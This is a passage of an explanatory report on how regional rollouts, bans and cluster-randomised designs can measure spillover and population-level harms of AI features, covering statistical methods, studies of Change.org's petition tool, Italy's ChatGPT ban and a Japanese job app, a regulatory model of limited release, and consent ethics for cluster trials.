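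In a simulation with 159 clusters and a true spillover effect of about 2.1, the ordinary comparison was off by 0.22 on average, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 69% of the time. Leung's method was off by 0.05, and its intervals contained the true value 95% of the time, but it discarded 11% of people and its standard error was about a tenth larger. In real data from a Kenyan trial of cash transfers, which covered 653 villages in 84 clusters, the method discarded 40% of the villages. The estimated total effect on household consumption rose by about a quarter, and its standard error by about half.

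A trial with eight regions would lose even more data. If the surroundings of a border town reach into one other region, that region gets the same treatment as the town's own region in only three of every seven random assignments. If they reach into two other regions, both get the same treatment as the town's own region in only one of every seven. Matching regions in pairs can make this worse, because similar regions are often neighbours and the two members of a pair always get opposite treatments.

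### Drawing regions around people's movements

Researchers can also redraw regions so that few people cross their borders. *Randomized Experimental Design via Geographic Clustering* (Rolnick, Aydin and colleagues, 2016) describes GeoCUTS, a program that does this with Google search data. The researchers took 1% of all searches over 28 days and laid a grid over the country. The more often the same browsers searched from two grid cells, the stronger the link between those cells. The program then divided the cells into regions of similar weight while breaking as few strong links as possible. Without being given a list of metropolitan areas, it put San Francisco, Berkeley and Palo Alto in one region and left out Sacramento.

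Rolnick and colleagues measure how well a set of regions contains its users with a score called Q. For each search in a region, they take the share of that user's searches that come from the same region, and average these shares. Q is 1 if nobody searches from more than one region. If people respond in proportion to the time they spend in treated regions, a comparison between regions recovers a fraction Q of the true effect on average. With a Q of 87%, a 2% effect would be measured as 1.74%. In the earlier formula, a is 1.74% and b is the remaining 0.26%, so with only eight regions the measured effect falls to 1.70%.

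The table gives the average Q for about 200 regions in the United States and about 50 in France. Frequent searchers are those who searched on more than 10 of the 28 days, and mobile searchers are those who searched from at least two grid cells.

| | GeoCUTS | American media markets | Simple grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, frequent searchers | 87% | 88% | 84% |
| US, mobile searchers | 79% | 80% | 76% |
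| France, frequent searchers | 84% | – | 83% |
| France, mobile searchers | 74% | – | 75% |

GeoCUTS did about as well as the media markets that the ratings company Nielsen had drawn by hand. On this measure it was only slightly better than a grid, and in one case slightly worse. But its borders cut only 4% of all links in the United States, compared with 7% for media markets and about 15% for the grid. Its main advantage is that it works in countries where nobody has drawn media markets.

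These figures are encouraging for harms that spread through travel, since even mobile searchers made most of their searches in one region. But Q measures only movement, so a region can have a Q of 100% while its residents receive scam messages from every other region.

### Larger regions or more regions

Larger regions have less spillover because a smaller share of their people live near a border. When GeoCUTS divided France into about 25 regions, 56% of mobile searchers' queries came from regions with a Q of at least 80%. With about 50 regions, the share was 42%.

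But merging regions to reduce leakage also makes the estimate noisier. If the company merged its eight regions into four, it would have only six possible allocations, and a two-sided randomisation test could not give a p-value below 0.33. With so few regions, the company has little room to reduce leakage this way.

Leung gives a rule for choosing the number of clusters in larger studies. It assumes that treatments farther than a distance r from a person can change that person's outcome by at most

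c × r^(−γ),

where c is the largest possible change and γ measures how fast spillover fades. On a map, γ must be greater than 2, and Leung recommends using 2 as a cautious value when nobody knows better. Doubling the distance then divides the limit by four. The recommended number of clusters is

k = A^(2γ/(2γ + 2)),

where A is the study area. With γ at 2, this is A^(2/3). The answer depends on the unit of length, so researchers have to choose a unit for which the assumed decay is believable.

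One of Leung's examples is a trial that used 80 clusters in an Indian slum of about 1.2 by 0.7 km. The rule gives 78 clusters if the unit is 35 metres, so that the limit on spillover at 70 metres is a quarter of the limit at 35 metres. If the unit is 100 metres, the rule gives only 19. The trial's researchers chose 80 using a standard power calculation, which assumes no spillover between clusters.

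For a country of 360,000 square kilometres, about the size of Germany, the rule gives eight regions if distance is measured in units of roughly 125 km. This is only a rough guide, because Leung derived the rule for large numbers of clusters with similar population densities. A scale of 125 km seems reasonable for spillovers through commuting, but far too short for spillovers through group chats.

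### Varying the treated share

Researchers can measure spillovers with randomised saturation, which varies the amount of spillover by treating different shares of people in different groups. In the Honduran village trial, for example, researchers randomly assigned the share of households to be treated in each village, then randomly chose which households to treat. *Maternal and child health intervention to promote behaviour change* explains that this allowed them to estimate spillover onto untreated households, assuming there was none between villages.

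An AI company could switch the companion feature on for 60% of accounts in some regions and 20% in others. Comparing people with and without the feature in the same region would estimate its direct effect. Comparing people without it in the 60% and 20% regions would estimate the extra spillover from raising the share from 20% to 60%. Estimating the whole spillover would require some regions at 0%. Hospital records don't show who has the feature, so researchers would have to link them to the company's accounts.

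Even without linked records, researchers could plot each region's total harm against its treated share. If harm barely changed until the treated share reached 20% and then rose steeply, that would suggest a threshold, such as the number of lost calls at which a crisis line drops its night shift. An ordinary rollout, with the feature either on or off across a whole region, can't detect such a threshold.

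The design needs many regions. With two regions at each of four shares, comparing any two shares uses only four regions. That again allows six possible arrangements, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.33. Liu and colleagues developed their tests partly for trials with few clusters at each share. When they applied the tests to an experiment in Malawi that offered cash transfers to different proportions of schoolgirls, they could not reject any of their hypotheses at the 5% level.

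Their method also assumes that nothing crosses from one cluster to another. Researchers can measure spillovers between regions by giving the feature to a larger share of regions in some parts of the country than in others. In the Kenyan cash trial, researchers similarly treated two-thirds of the villages in some clusters and one-third in others, to check whether untreated villages did better when more of the villages around them received cash. But every cluster had some treated villages, so, as Leung points out, the design can't identify the effect of raising the share from zero to two-thirds without further assumptions.

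A company with eight regions could divide the country into two halves, treating three of the four regions in one half and one of the four in the other. A single coin toss would decide which half had three treated regions. Spillover that reached both halves equally would still cancel out when the halves were compared.

### Why the overall level stays hidden

*Embracing Spillover* (Watson, Hancock and colleagues, July 2026) models each person's outcome as the sum of a baseline, the effect of the person's own treatment, and spillover from every treated source, which depends on how far away the source is. It proves that in common cluster designs, researchers can learn how spillover changes with distance but not its overall level, whatever the sample size.

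Every region is within reach of almost the same number of treated regions. If spillover were larger by the same amount at every distance, outcomes would therefore rise by nearly the same amount everywhere, as they would with a stronger national trend. The rise would differ slightly between treated and untreated regions because a treated region's effect on itself doesn't count as spillover, but a different value for that effect can absorb the difference.

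For example, suppose the eight regions form a ring, so that each has two neighbours and five more distant regions. The company treats four of them. Here are two possible explanations of the changes in self-harm that year:

| | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|
| National trend without the feature | 3.0% | 1.4% |
| Effect of the feature in its own region | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| Spillover from each treated neighbour | 0.5% | 0.9% |
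| Spillover from each distant treated region | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Full-rollout effect | 3.5% | 6.7% |

In a control region with two treated neighbours and two distant treated regions, self-harm rises by 3.0 + 1.0 + 0.2 = 4.2% under A and by 1.4 + 1.8 + 1.0 = 4.2% under B. In a treated region with one treated neighbour and two distant treated regions, it rises by 5.7% under both. A and B give the same rise for every region in all 70 allocations, so no analysis of the results can distinguish them, although the full-rollout effect is almost twice as large under B.

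Researchers can still estimate that a treated neighbour adds 0.4 percentage points more than a distant treated region, because this difference is the same under both explanations. Under both, simply comparing the two groups' averages also gives about 1.8% on average over all the allocations. Watson and colleagues' general formula for that comparison reduces to a − b/7 when there are eight equal regions.

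Switching regions on in waves doesn't reveal the level of spillover. The number of treated regions changes with each wave, but standard analyses let the national trend vary freely from period to period, so the trend absorbs any resulting change in spillover. Spacing regions further apart doesn't reveal the level either, and Watson and colleagues argue that it makes the assumption of no spillover impossible to check over the distances that matter.

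The proof covers designs in which every treated source can affect everyone and the effects of different sources add together. If spillovers combine in a more complicated way, the exact formulas no longer hold. But the basic difficulty remains, because researchers want to compare the results with a country where nobody has the feature, and no such country exists during the study.

### What it takes to recover the level

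Watson and colleagues list changes to the design that would let researchers estimate the level. Each requires an assumption of its own.

| Change | What it provides | What researchers must assume |
|---|---|---|
| Sentinel units | People whom no treated region can affect | They would otherwise have the same average outcome as everyone else |
| Baseline period with a restricted trend | Outcomes from before the launch | No national shock arrives at the same time as the launch |
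| Randomised saturation | Exposure that varies at random | Spillovers are local, and researchers know who can affect whom |
| Limited range | People with different numbers of treated sources in range | Spillovers stop at a known distance |

In an example with 30 clusters, sentinel units and randomised saturation provided the most information. But sentinel units would be hard to find for an AI feature. People in another country with the same language read much of the same AI-written content and may receive the same scams. People without internet access still have relatives who are online, and probably differ from everyone else in their risk of self-harm.

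Hospitals already have records for a baseline period, but the trend without the rollout is harder to establish. If researchers assume that national self-harm would have stayed level, they will attribute a national rise with any other cause to spillover from the four treated regions. They must then double that amount to predict the effect of treating all eight, so an unrelated rise of 1% inflates the estimated full-rollout effect by 2 percentage points. Irish self-harm rates typically moved by 4% a year, which would produce an error of 8 points. Researchers can use records from before the launch to check whether the assumed trend used to fit, but not whether something else changed in the month of the launch.

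The assumption that spillover has a limited range is only partly testable. If spillover stops at 200 km, the curve relating spillover to distance should be flat beyond that point. A curve that keeps falling would refute the assumption, but a flat one would not confirm it, because spillover could have levelled off at 1% rather than at zero. Buffers rely on the same kind of assumption.

Watson and colleagues also recommend estimating the level only if the standard error of the estimate is smaller than the error researchers might make by assuming a value. When spillover is weak, an ordinary comparison can be more accurate overall than one that tries to correct for it.

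Leung offers a different solution, which is to assume a limit on spillover and widen the confidence interval accordingly. Using the decay assumption from the rule for the number of clusters, the interval becomes

estimate ± (4c × r^(−γ) + 1.96 × standard error),

where r is now the radius within which everyone's surroundings must have the same treatment status. (The published formula also multiplies the first term by √k, but Leung's derivation leads to the version here.) Suppose spillover could change self-harm by at most 3%, γ is 2, and the unit of length is 50 km. For regions with a radius of 200 km, Leung's default r is 100 km, or 2 units. The first term is 4 × 3% × ¼, or 3%. The interval therefore extends 3 percentage points in each direction before allowing for any chance variation, which is already more than the 2% effect the researchers are looking for. To bring the first term down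 to half a point, γ would have to be about 4.6.

Malaria researchers can base such numbers on models of transmission and on experiments that mark, release and recapture mosquitoes. Nobody has comparable data for an AI assistant. Leung sketches an experiment that could provide some. Researchers would treat only the people in a ring at a certain distance from the centre of a cluster, measure outcomes at the centre, and use different distances in different clusters. A company could run this with towns around a city to see how far a feature's effects spread through ordinary contact, but it would measure only spillover that weakens with distance.

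### When kilometres are the wrong measure

Many effects of an AI assistant don't weaken with distance. Michler, Josephson and colleagues (2026), in *Treatment Geometry and Causal Identification with Earth Observation Data*, warn that distance can be a poor proxy for exposure when effects travel through social, market or ownership networks. A teenager may play an online game every evening with their closest friend, who lives 800 km away. Excluding people within 50 km of the regional border would not remove that connection, but it would remove people who have never met anyone from the other side.

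Watson and colleagues' mathematics works with any measure of distance. For self-harm, researchers could treat two regions as close if their residents often call or message each other. For employment they could use trade, and for scams, a shared language. They could then check whether control regions with strong ties to treated regions worsened more than those with weak ties. A clear difference would be good evidence of spillover, although the overall level of spillover would still be unknown. Leung's results are less flexible because they require compact clusters, and clusters built from online ties would probably not be compact.

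Online platforms already group people by their ties. *Scalable Network-Aware Experiment Design for Two-Sided Marketplaces* (Su and Yan, 2026) describes how LinkedIn measures the effect of a change for readers on the people whose posts they read. The company tries to put each author's readers in the same treatment group as the author. In an earlier version of the method, 30% of authors' connections, weighted by interaction, were to readers in the opposite group. Discarding every author with more than 20% of connections in the opposite group removed 85% of authors but reduced the overall share only to 28.7%, because the discarded authors' readers still interacted with the remaining authors. Removing the authors with the highest shares in small steps, and reassigning their readers each time, reduced it to below 10%. Su and Yan accept that grouping can't remove the rest, and they correct for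 it with a statistical model.

LinkedIn can randomise online communities because it records the outcomes itself. No single hospital or coroner covers a group of friends scattered over eight regions, so a study of self-harm that randomised such communities would have to link individual medical records or rely on surveys.

A scam sent to a million random addresses, or a story on the national news, is as likely to reach a distant region as a nearby one, so researchers would have to trace such effects directly. Police could record which fraud victims in control regions received AI-written messages, and the company could check how many of those messages came from accounts in treated regions. Felton recommends surveys, interviews and ethnography to find out how often social media reaches people who don't use it. The same methods could show how often people in control regions deal with someone who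 has the new feature.

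## What actual regional rollouts and bans of AI tools have shown

Several AI tools became available in some places before others, and one government banned a chatbot for four weeks. Researchers studying these cases have usually compared only two to four regions.

### Change.org's petition writer

In 2023 the petition website Change.org added a tool, built on an OpenAI model, that drafts a petition from a short description of the cause. The company tested it on some users in the United States, Britain and Canada from April, and gave it to everyone there on October 2. Australians got it in late December. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2026) compared the eleven weeks from October 2 with the 65 weeks before the tests began, using difference-in-differences with Australia as the only control country.

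| Outcome | Before the tool | Estimated effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median length | 110 words | +54 words | 47 to 60 |
| Median reading level | Grade 8 | +1.5 grades | 1.1 to 1.8 |
| Average similarity of two petitions (scale −1 to 1) | 0.24 | +0.056 | 0.049 to 0.063 |
| Share with a comment within 30 days | 35% | −2.5 points | −6.4 to 1.3 |

The share of petitions that reached ten signatures also fell (p = 0.001). Yet when independent raters scored 417 petitions on a five-point scale, those written with access to the tool averaged 0.70 points higher for writing quality and 0.66 points higher for persuasiveness. Corpus and colleagues suggest that the drafts may have lacked local knowledge, that readers may have suspected AI use, or that people who put less work into a petition may have done less to share it.

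They also measured something close to an adoption gap. In the last week of the comparison, their classifier labelled 68% of petitions in the treated countries as AI-written, compared with 28% in Australia, where people could still use ChatGPT. This 40-percentage-point gap is twice the one assumed for the companion feature.

### Whether monthly clusters suit four countries

The intervals in the table come from standard errors clustered by month. They allow for events that affect several countries in the same month, but they treat different months as independent, so they don't account for an event that affects one country for several months. Australia held a national referendum on Indigenous representation on October 14, 2023, less than two weeks into the comparison. If the campaign and its aftermath made Australians comment more on petitions until Christmas, the tool would appear to have hurt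 petitions in the other three countries. The estimates for all three months after the launch would be biased in the same direction, but the standard errors would be calculated as if they were independent.

Only three of the 18 months of data come after the launch. The simulations by Alvarez and colleagues showed how often so few treated clusters produce false alarms.

Corpus and colleagues also report standard errors clustered by country, but these are as unreliable with one control region as with one treated region. If Change.org had drawn lots to decide which of the four countries would wait, a randomisation test could not have given a p-value below 0.25. Corpus and colleagues left New Zealand and India, which also got the tool late, out of the main analysis because their earlier trends differed. A further check with synthetic controls that included both countries gave similar results,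 but even three treated and three untreated countries could not give a two-sided p-value below 0.1 in a randomisation test.

The evidence that the tool changed the text of petitions is convincing. The median petition became about 50% longer, and petitions changed in all three treated countries. The gap between those countries and Australia began to close when Australia got the tool. Any other explanation would need a cause that lengthened petitions in the three countries in October and in Australia in December. The verb "implement" also became more common in petition titles on the same timetable.

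The effects on success are much less certain, because ordinary national events could produce a change of 2.5 points. Australia supplied only about 200 petitions a week, so chance in the Australian figures alone gives the estimate a standard error of about 1.1 points. The size of the estimate also depends on the baseline. In most weeks after the launch, the share of petitions with a comment was about 5 points lower relative to the last week before the tests, but the average fall relative to all 65 earlier weeks was about 2.5 points.

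Corpus and colleagues looked for supporting evidence among 4,611 people in the treated countries who had written at least two petitions. Among people who gained access to the tool between petitions, the odds of getting a comment were 25% lower for the second petition than for the first. The odds fell by 34% among people who had the tool both times and by 18% among people who had it neither time, though the 18% fall was not statistically significant. Since the largest fall was among people whose access had not changed, this is weak evidence that the tool did any damage.

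The tool appears to have changed the petitions greatly, but it probably did not make them much more successful. The data can't distinguish a small loss from no effect. They also can't reveal a loss that Australian petitions shared, as would have happened if AI-written petitions had made readers everywhere more suspicious.

### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

On March 31, 2023, Italy's data-protection authority banned ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and OpenAI blocked users in Italy until April 28. Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, used the ban to study software developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They followed 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the four-week ban to four weeks after it. They measured productivity by adding up new projects, changes to code and proposed changes.

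During the ban, productivity in Italy fell by 6.4% relative to France and Portugal, with a 95% interval from about 2% to 10%. Use of new programming languages fell by 8.4%, which was significant only at the 10% level. Reviews, bug reports and discussions did not change measurably during the ban but were 9.6% above their earlier level after it ended.

These margins of error come from standard errors clustered by user. They treat tens of thousands of developers as independent, although only one country lost access. If a lottery had picked one of the three countries for the ban, the smallest possible p-value would have been 0.33.

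The weekly estimates from Bonabi and colleagues show why this matters. The table averages them over four-week periods.

| Period | Italian productivity relative to France and Portugal (last week before the ban = 1) |
|---|---|
| Weeks 8 to 5 before the ban | 1.04 |
| Weeks 4 to 1 before the ban | 0.99 |
| The ban | 0.95 |
| The four weeks after it | 1.01 |

Productivity in Italy was already falling before the ban. The drop during the ban is only about 4% when measured against the last four weeks before it instead of all eight. A straight line fitted to those eight weeks predicts an average of 0.95 during the ban, which matches the observed average. Bonabi and colleagues note that no earlier week differed significantly from the last week before the ban, but that test has little power to detect a slow decline.

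The best evidence for a real effect is that productivity recovered after the ban, whereas extending the same line would have given a further fall to 0.91. But most of the drop came in the first and fourth weeks, and the fourth included Liberation Day, which fell on a Tuesday. Portugal also has a holiday on that date, but France does not. Bonabi and colleagues adjusted for the number of working days, but this would not account for people who also took the Monday off.

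### Other studies of the ban

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, studied the same ban on the same website but found no overall effect. They compared over 36,000 users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain on four working days before the ban and four after it. On a typical day, about 23% of users produced something. The estimated change in this share due to the ban was 0.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.8.

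The two studies disagree most about beginners. Kreitmeir and Raschky found that among users who had joined GitHub in 2017 or later, the share producing something rose by about 2 percentage points, and project owners accepted more of these users' proposed changes. They suggest that ChatGPT had been giving inexperienced programmers faulty code. Bonabi and colleagues found that productivity fell by 15% among the newest quarter of users and did not change significantly among the rest.

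Bonabi and colleagues argue that four days are too few to judge software work, which goes through cycles of design, coding and testing. But they estimated a fall of 8% in the first week of the ban, larger than in any other week. The studies also used different control countries, measures and definitions of a beginner. If such choices can reverse the sign of an effect, the published standard errors leave out much of the uncertainty.

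An earlier draft by the same two researchers, since replaced by the 2024 paper, had a more dramatic result. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) reported that the output of Italian developers fell by about 50% in the first two working days. That figure was based on the share of users listing an employer or other organisation who released software on a given day, which fell by 1.2 percentage points from an average of 2.4%. Broader measures of these users' output did not change significantly, and neither did releases by other users.

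*The impact of generative AI on information processing*, by Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, compared Italian financial analysts with foreign analysts who covered the same companies. During the ban, the Italian analysts used less AI-generated text and issued fewer earnings forecasts. This comparison is better than one between whole countries because news about a company reaches both groups. It could still mislead if something else kept Italian analysts busy that April.

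*Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (2023), an earlier paper by the same team, reported that Italian companies with more exposure to generative AI underperformed less exposed ones by around 9% during the ban. That is a very large effect for a four-week ban on a chatbot, and any other bad news for technology-heavy companies that month would have had the same result.

### How many people got round the ban

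Nobody counted the people who got around Italy's ban on ChatGPT, but there is indirect evidence from searches and network use. In the first draft of their paper, Kreitmeir and Raschky used data from other EU countries to estimate what would have happened in Italy without the ban. On the first working day of the ban, Google searches about VPNs were 52 points higher than expected on a 100-point scale, and the excess faded over the next three days. Use of Tor bridges, which are unlisted entry points to a network that hides a user's location, was about 9% higher than expected that week, while ordinary Tor use hardly changed.

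TechRadar's *VPN downloads skyrocket following Italy ChatGPT ban* quotes an estimate by AtlasVPN that VPN traffic from Italy rose by 400%. AtlasVPN sold VPNs, so it had a commercial interest in the figure, and the percentage doesn't show how many people were involved. The fall in AI-generated text among analysts suggests that the ban stopped some people from using ChatGPT.

Bonabi and colleagues tried to rule out bias from VPNs by looking only at the first week of the ban, when they thought few people would have been using one, and got similar results. But searches for VPNs peaked that week, so the check is not very reassuring. In any case, people who got round the ban would make its effect look smaller. If half of the developers who used ChatGPT kept their access, the effect of taking it away from all of them would be about twice the estimate.

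People could also switch to other tools. Kreitmeir and Raschky write that Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude were still accessible in Italy, but Bonabi and colleagues give European release dates for both chatbots that fall after the study ended. Both teams agree that GitHub Copilot, a paid tool that completes code, kept working. Bonabi and colleagues found a fall of 5% in projects written in languages that Copilot fully supported and 8.5% in projects written in other languages. They read this as evidence that few people switched to Copilot. However, switching would produce a difference in this direction, and the estimates are too imprecise to settle the question.

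### One prefecture against another

*Designing Recommendation Exposure and Favorite Lists* (Sekiya, Otani and colleagues, 2026) reports a regional experiment with one region in each group, the smallest number possible. It tested a recommendation system, not an assistant, on Timee, a Japanese app for finding single shifts of work. Workers on Timee save jobs they like and get a notification when the employer posts a shift. The existing system showed workers the jobs they were most likely to save, even if those employers rarely needed anyone. The new one favoured jobs with unfilled shifts.

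The researchers randomly assigned the new system to Aomori prefecture and kept the old one in neighbouring Iwate, from January 12 to February 11, 2026. They randomised whole prefectures rather than individuals because workers compete for the same shifts, so a worker with the new recommendations might have taken a shift that someone in the control group would otherwise have got. With smaller areas, many people would have searched for work across the boundary. Few people commute between Aomori and Iwate because mountains and poor transport links separate them. The two prefectures also have similar wages and workers of similar ages.

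Sekiya and colleagues estimate that the new system produced 9 more matches a day between workers and shifts, with a standard error of 4.4. The usual number of matches is confidential, so readers can't work out the percentage increase. The share of posted shifts that workers filled did not change. It was already about 84% to 85%. The researchers add that saved lists grow slowly, so a month may have been too short to affect it.

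The standard error allows for correlation between one day and the next, but the comparison still depends on a single random assignment between two prefectures, so a two-sided randomisation test would always give a p-value of 1. If heavy snow in late January led businesses in Aomori to hire more people to clear it, matches would rise there and not in Iwate, and 41 days of records from two prefectures would not be enough to separate the effect of the snow from that of the software. The baseline was also only ten days long, because the researchers wanted to avoid the unusual demand around New Year.

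Sekiya and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They describe their estimates as "evidence from this realized rollout" and say that the usual theory for large numbers of clusters does not support them. They treat the regression as a summary of what happened after the launch. They also report results closer to the change itself, such as the average job that appeared in recommendations reaching 0.57 more workers a day. Yet they mark the rise in matches as significant at the 5% level, and state without qualification in the abstract that the experiment increased matches. A critic would accept that the system changed what people saw, but would want evidence from more prefectures before believing that it created jobs.

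### Facebook at American colleges

An older rollout, Facebook's, gave researchers many more groups to compare. The site opened at Harvard in February 2004 and spread from college to college before opening to the general public in September 2006. In *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin combined the dates Facebook reached 775 colleges with more than 430,000 responses to a health survey of American students. They found that Facebook's arrival worsened an index of students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations.

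Facebook had so many separate launches because it admitted people through their college email addresses. Students at colleges that were still waiting could not easily join, and most of the people students wanted to find on Facebook were on their own campus. Companies have no such reason to open an AI assistant to one community at a time, so they usually launch it in whole countries. The survey also already existed, and users and non-users answered the same questions before and after the launch.

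The effect was probably easier to find because so many students joined. If 85% did and nobody else was affected, a change of 0.085 standard deviations across the college means a change of 0.10 per user. We assumed the same rise in loneliness earlier for users of the companion feature, but with an adoption gap of 20 percentage points, the rise across a region was only 0.02.

Facebook's rollout was not random. It started at selective colleges, so the study depends on the assumption that students' mental health would otherwise have followed similar trends at early and late colleges. But the study covers hundreds of colleges and many launch dates, so a local event at one college, such as a change of counselling staff, has little influence on the result. In the Change.org study, by contrast, an event in Australia affects the whole control group.

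### School bans and features withheld from Europe

New York City and Los Angeles, the two largest US school districts, announced bans on student use of generative AI in September 2026. New York's ban covers elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles's covers all students, according to Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* (2026). Researchers could compare exam results there with those in other large cities. But officials may have chosen the bans because AI use was already causing trouble, and although the districts contain many schools, the comparison would be based on only two policy decisions. Both cities had also recently restricted phones in schools, which could affect results.

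New York offers a slightly better comparison because its ban exempts high schools. Researchers could check whether results in the lower grades improve relative to high school results more in New York than in other cities. Pupils can still use AI at home, however, so the ban may barely change their total use, and researchers would then learn little about how AI affects learning.

Features that companies withhold from Europe, such as ChatGPT Health, allow similar comparisons between countries, but nobody appears to have published a study of harm based on them yet. About thirty countries go without some of these features. Most of them share the same EU rules, and a company usually withholds or releases a feature in all of them at once, so they provide far fewer than thirty independent comparisons.

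### How far these outcomes are from the harms of concern

| Case | Treated and control groups | Time with different access | Main outcomes | Smallest two-sided p-value if assigned by lot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change.org | 3 countries, 1 country | 11 weeks | Petition text, comments, signatures | 0.25 |
| Italy's ban (Bonabi and colleagues) | 1 country, 2 countries | 4 weeks | Activity on GitHub | 0.33 |
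| Timee | 1 prefecture, 1 prefecture | 1 month | Matches between workers and shifts | 1 |
| Facebook | Hundreds of colleges, at different dates | Up to 2.5 years | Students' mental health | Far below 0.05 |

None of the three AI studies measured self-harm, loneliness, fraud or learning in school. Their outcomes come from website or app records, which log events within seconds and cost almost nothing to collect. These records omit people who don't use the service, so they can't show a population-level effect.

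The clearest effects were large and followed directly from using the tool. For example, a program that writes petitions made them 49% longer. Less direct effects were harder to establish. The Change.org study could not determine whether fewer petitions got a comment, and two teams disagreed about whether Italian developers became less productive. In the running example, the companion feature raises self-harm by only 2%, through a longer and less certain chain of causes than any of these.

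Researchers could still look up self-harm emergencies in Italy for April 2023, but they would probably learn little. If a tenth of Italians used ChatGPT at the time and losing it changed their risk by 10%, the national rate would have changed by 1% for four weeks. By comparison, the Irish rate typically changes by 4% from one year to the next.

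## Consent, incentives and the decision to stop

None of the companies in these cases released its tool to measure harm, and companies have good reasons not to. A company that holds the companion feature back in four regions for a year gives up a year's revenue from it there. If the study finds harm, people can use the result against the company in court. If it finds none, critics can attribute that to the small number of regions. A government may want the answer more, but it can't switch the feature on and off itself, so the study requires either a company that volunteers or a regulator that compels one to take part.

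### A model of testing before release

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) models a developer's choice between selling an AI product to everyone at once and selling it to a limited number of people first. Each person's use of the product harms everyone else a little, for example by making fraud easier, but nobody knows by how much. The limited release may reveal the size of the harm, after which the developer either sells to everyone or withdraws the product.

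Suppose the companion feature is worth $10 a month to each user, after subtracting any harm to that user. Each user also costs other people a total of either $0 or $40 a month, and a regulator thinks the two are equally likely. The expected cost is $20 a month, so a full release would lose society an average of $10 per user a month. But the developer can charge each user $10 and bears almost none of the $20, so it launches everywhere without a test.

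A regulator who counted everyone's losses would test first. In the model, the chance that a test on μ people reveals the harm is

(μ/κ)^α,

where κ is the number of people needed to be certain of an answer, and α is between 0 and 1, so early users provide more information than later ones. Suppose that κ is the whole population, that α is ½, and that the period after the test matters as much as the test itself. The best test then covers a sixteenth of the population and has a one-in-four chance of giving an answer. In a larger test, the expected loss of $10 on each extra person would outweigh the value of the extra information.

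Economists' usual remedy is to tax the developer for the harm. If the developer had to pay for harm after the event, and agreed with the regulator about the odds of harm, it would choose the same test as the regulator. But Guerreiro and colleagues assume that developers are more optimistic than society. A developer who is sure the feature is harmless expects never to pay, so it still launches everywhere. Limited liability makes this worse, because a company can't pay for a disaster that costs more than the company has.

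The regulator could instead charge the expected $20 per user in advance. If the developer thinks there is a three-quarters chance that the feature is harmless, it expects more from a test than the regulator does, and tests on 14% of the population instead of 6%. To correct for this, the regulator would need to know what the developer believes, and developers could lower their tax by pretending to be pessimistic. In this model, developers value information, but they release untested products too readily and expose too many people when they do test.

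Guerreiro and colleagues conclude that the regulator should limit the number of users directly. It should first allow full release if the expected benefit exceeds the expected harm, and otherwise cap the release at the best size for a test. After the test, it should either allow full release or order withdrawal, depending on the results. In the model, this achieves the best possible outcome without anyone having to know the developer's beliefs. They note that financial regulators already run "sandboxes" in which firms try products on limited groups of customers. Developers sometimes limit a release voluntarily, as Anthropic did in April 2026 with its Claude Mythos model under Project Glasswing, but that release had no randomly chosen control group.

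### Whether a small release reveals the harm

In the model, harm to others is proportional to the number of users, wherever they live. Suppose instead that a local crisis line drops its night shift once 20% of residents use the feature. A million test users spread over 16 million people are 6% of the population, so no night shift closes. If the same million live in one region of two million, they are half its population, and the night shift there closes. A regional release can therefore reveal harms that a scattered release of the same size would miss, though not those that appear only when the whole country has the feature, such as a nationwide collapse in bookkeepers' wages.

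The model also assumes that, apart from noise, harm during the test equals long-run harm on average. This assumption fails for a dependence that takes two years to form, because a one-year test would consistently understate the harm. The model further assumes that withdrawing the product undoes its release. If withdrawal can't do that, a test has no value in the model, and the regulator has to allow or forbid the product at the start. The grief of people who lost their Soulmate companions suggests that withdrawing a companion only partly undoes its release.

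The formula for learning also does not account for the number of regions, and a study of eight regions would rarely detect a 2% rise in self-harm. Under the two-stage rule, an uninformative test leaves the regulator as pessimistic as before, so the product stays off the market. A regulator who applied the rule literally to eight-region studies would block many harmless features.

### Whose consent the study needs

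Weijer, Grimshaw and colleagues (2012), in *Ottawa Statement on the Ethical Design and Conduct of Cluster Randomized Trials*, give 15 recommendations for health research. It is still the only international ethics guidance specific to cluster trials, according to *Identifying ethical issues in stepped-wedge cluster randomized trials*. Applied to the companion feature, its definition of a research participant gives roughly these answers:

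| Person | Participant? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| User in a treated region | Yes | The company intends the feature for them |
| Potential user in a control region | Yes | The study may affect them by withholding the feature |
| Non-user in a treated region | Probably not | The feature is not aimed at them |
| Patient in the hospital statistics | Not for that reason | Researchers receive only anonymous records |

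This is awkward for a study meant to measure effects on everyone, including non-users. *Gaps in the Ottawa Statement* (Goldstein, du Toit and colleagues, 2025) lists 24 questions that the guidance leaves open, including what researchers owe to "research bystanders", such as people who live near a release of mosquitoes in a dengue trial. *The ethics of cluster randomized trials requires further evaluation* argues that patients whom a trial affects only indirectly may also count as research subjects. If so, a non-user who can't get through to a crisis line at night may have a claim to protection.

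Participants must give informed consent unless an ethics committee waives the requirement. Weijer and colleagues allow a waiver only if the study would be infeasible without one and poses no more than minimal risk, meaning the risks of daily life. A trial of the companion feature would probably meet neither condition. Seeking consent is feasible because the company can ask each user on screen before the first conversation, and researchers who are looking for extra suicide attempts would struggle to show that the risk is minimal.

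In many trials, asking for consent can distort the comparison. An Australian trial, *Data-driven collaborative QUality improvement in Cardiac Rehabilitation (QUICR) to increase program completion*, received a waiver because asking for individual consent might have produced a biased selection of patients. This bias is less of a concern in a regional study, because hospital statistics include people who refuse. Refusals mainly reduce the difference in adoption between regions with and without the rollout. If a quarter of potential users decline, a difference of 20 percentage points falls to 15, and the expected rise in self-harm falls from 2% to 1.5%.

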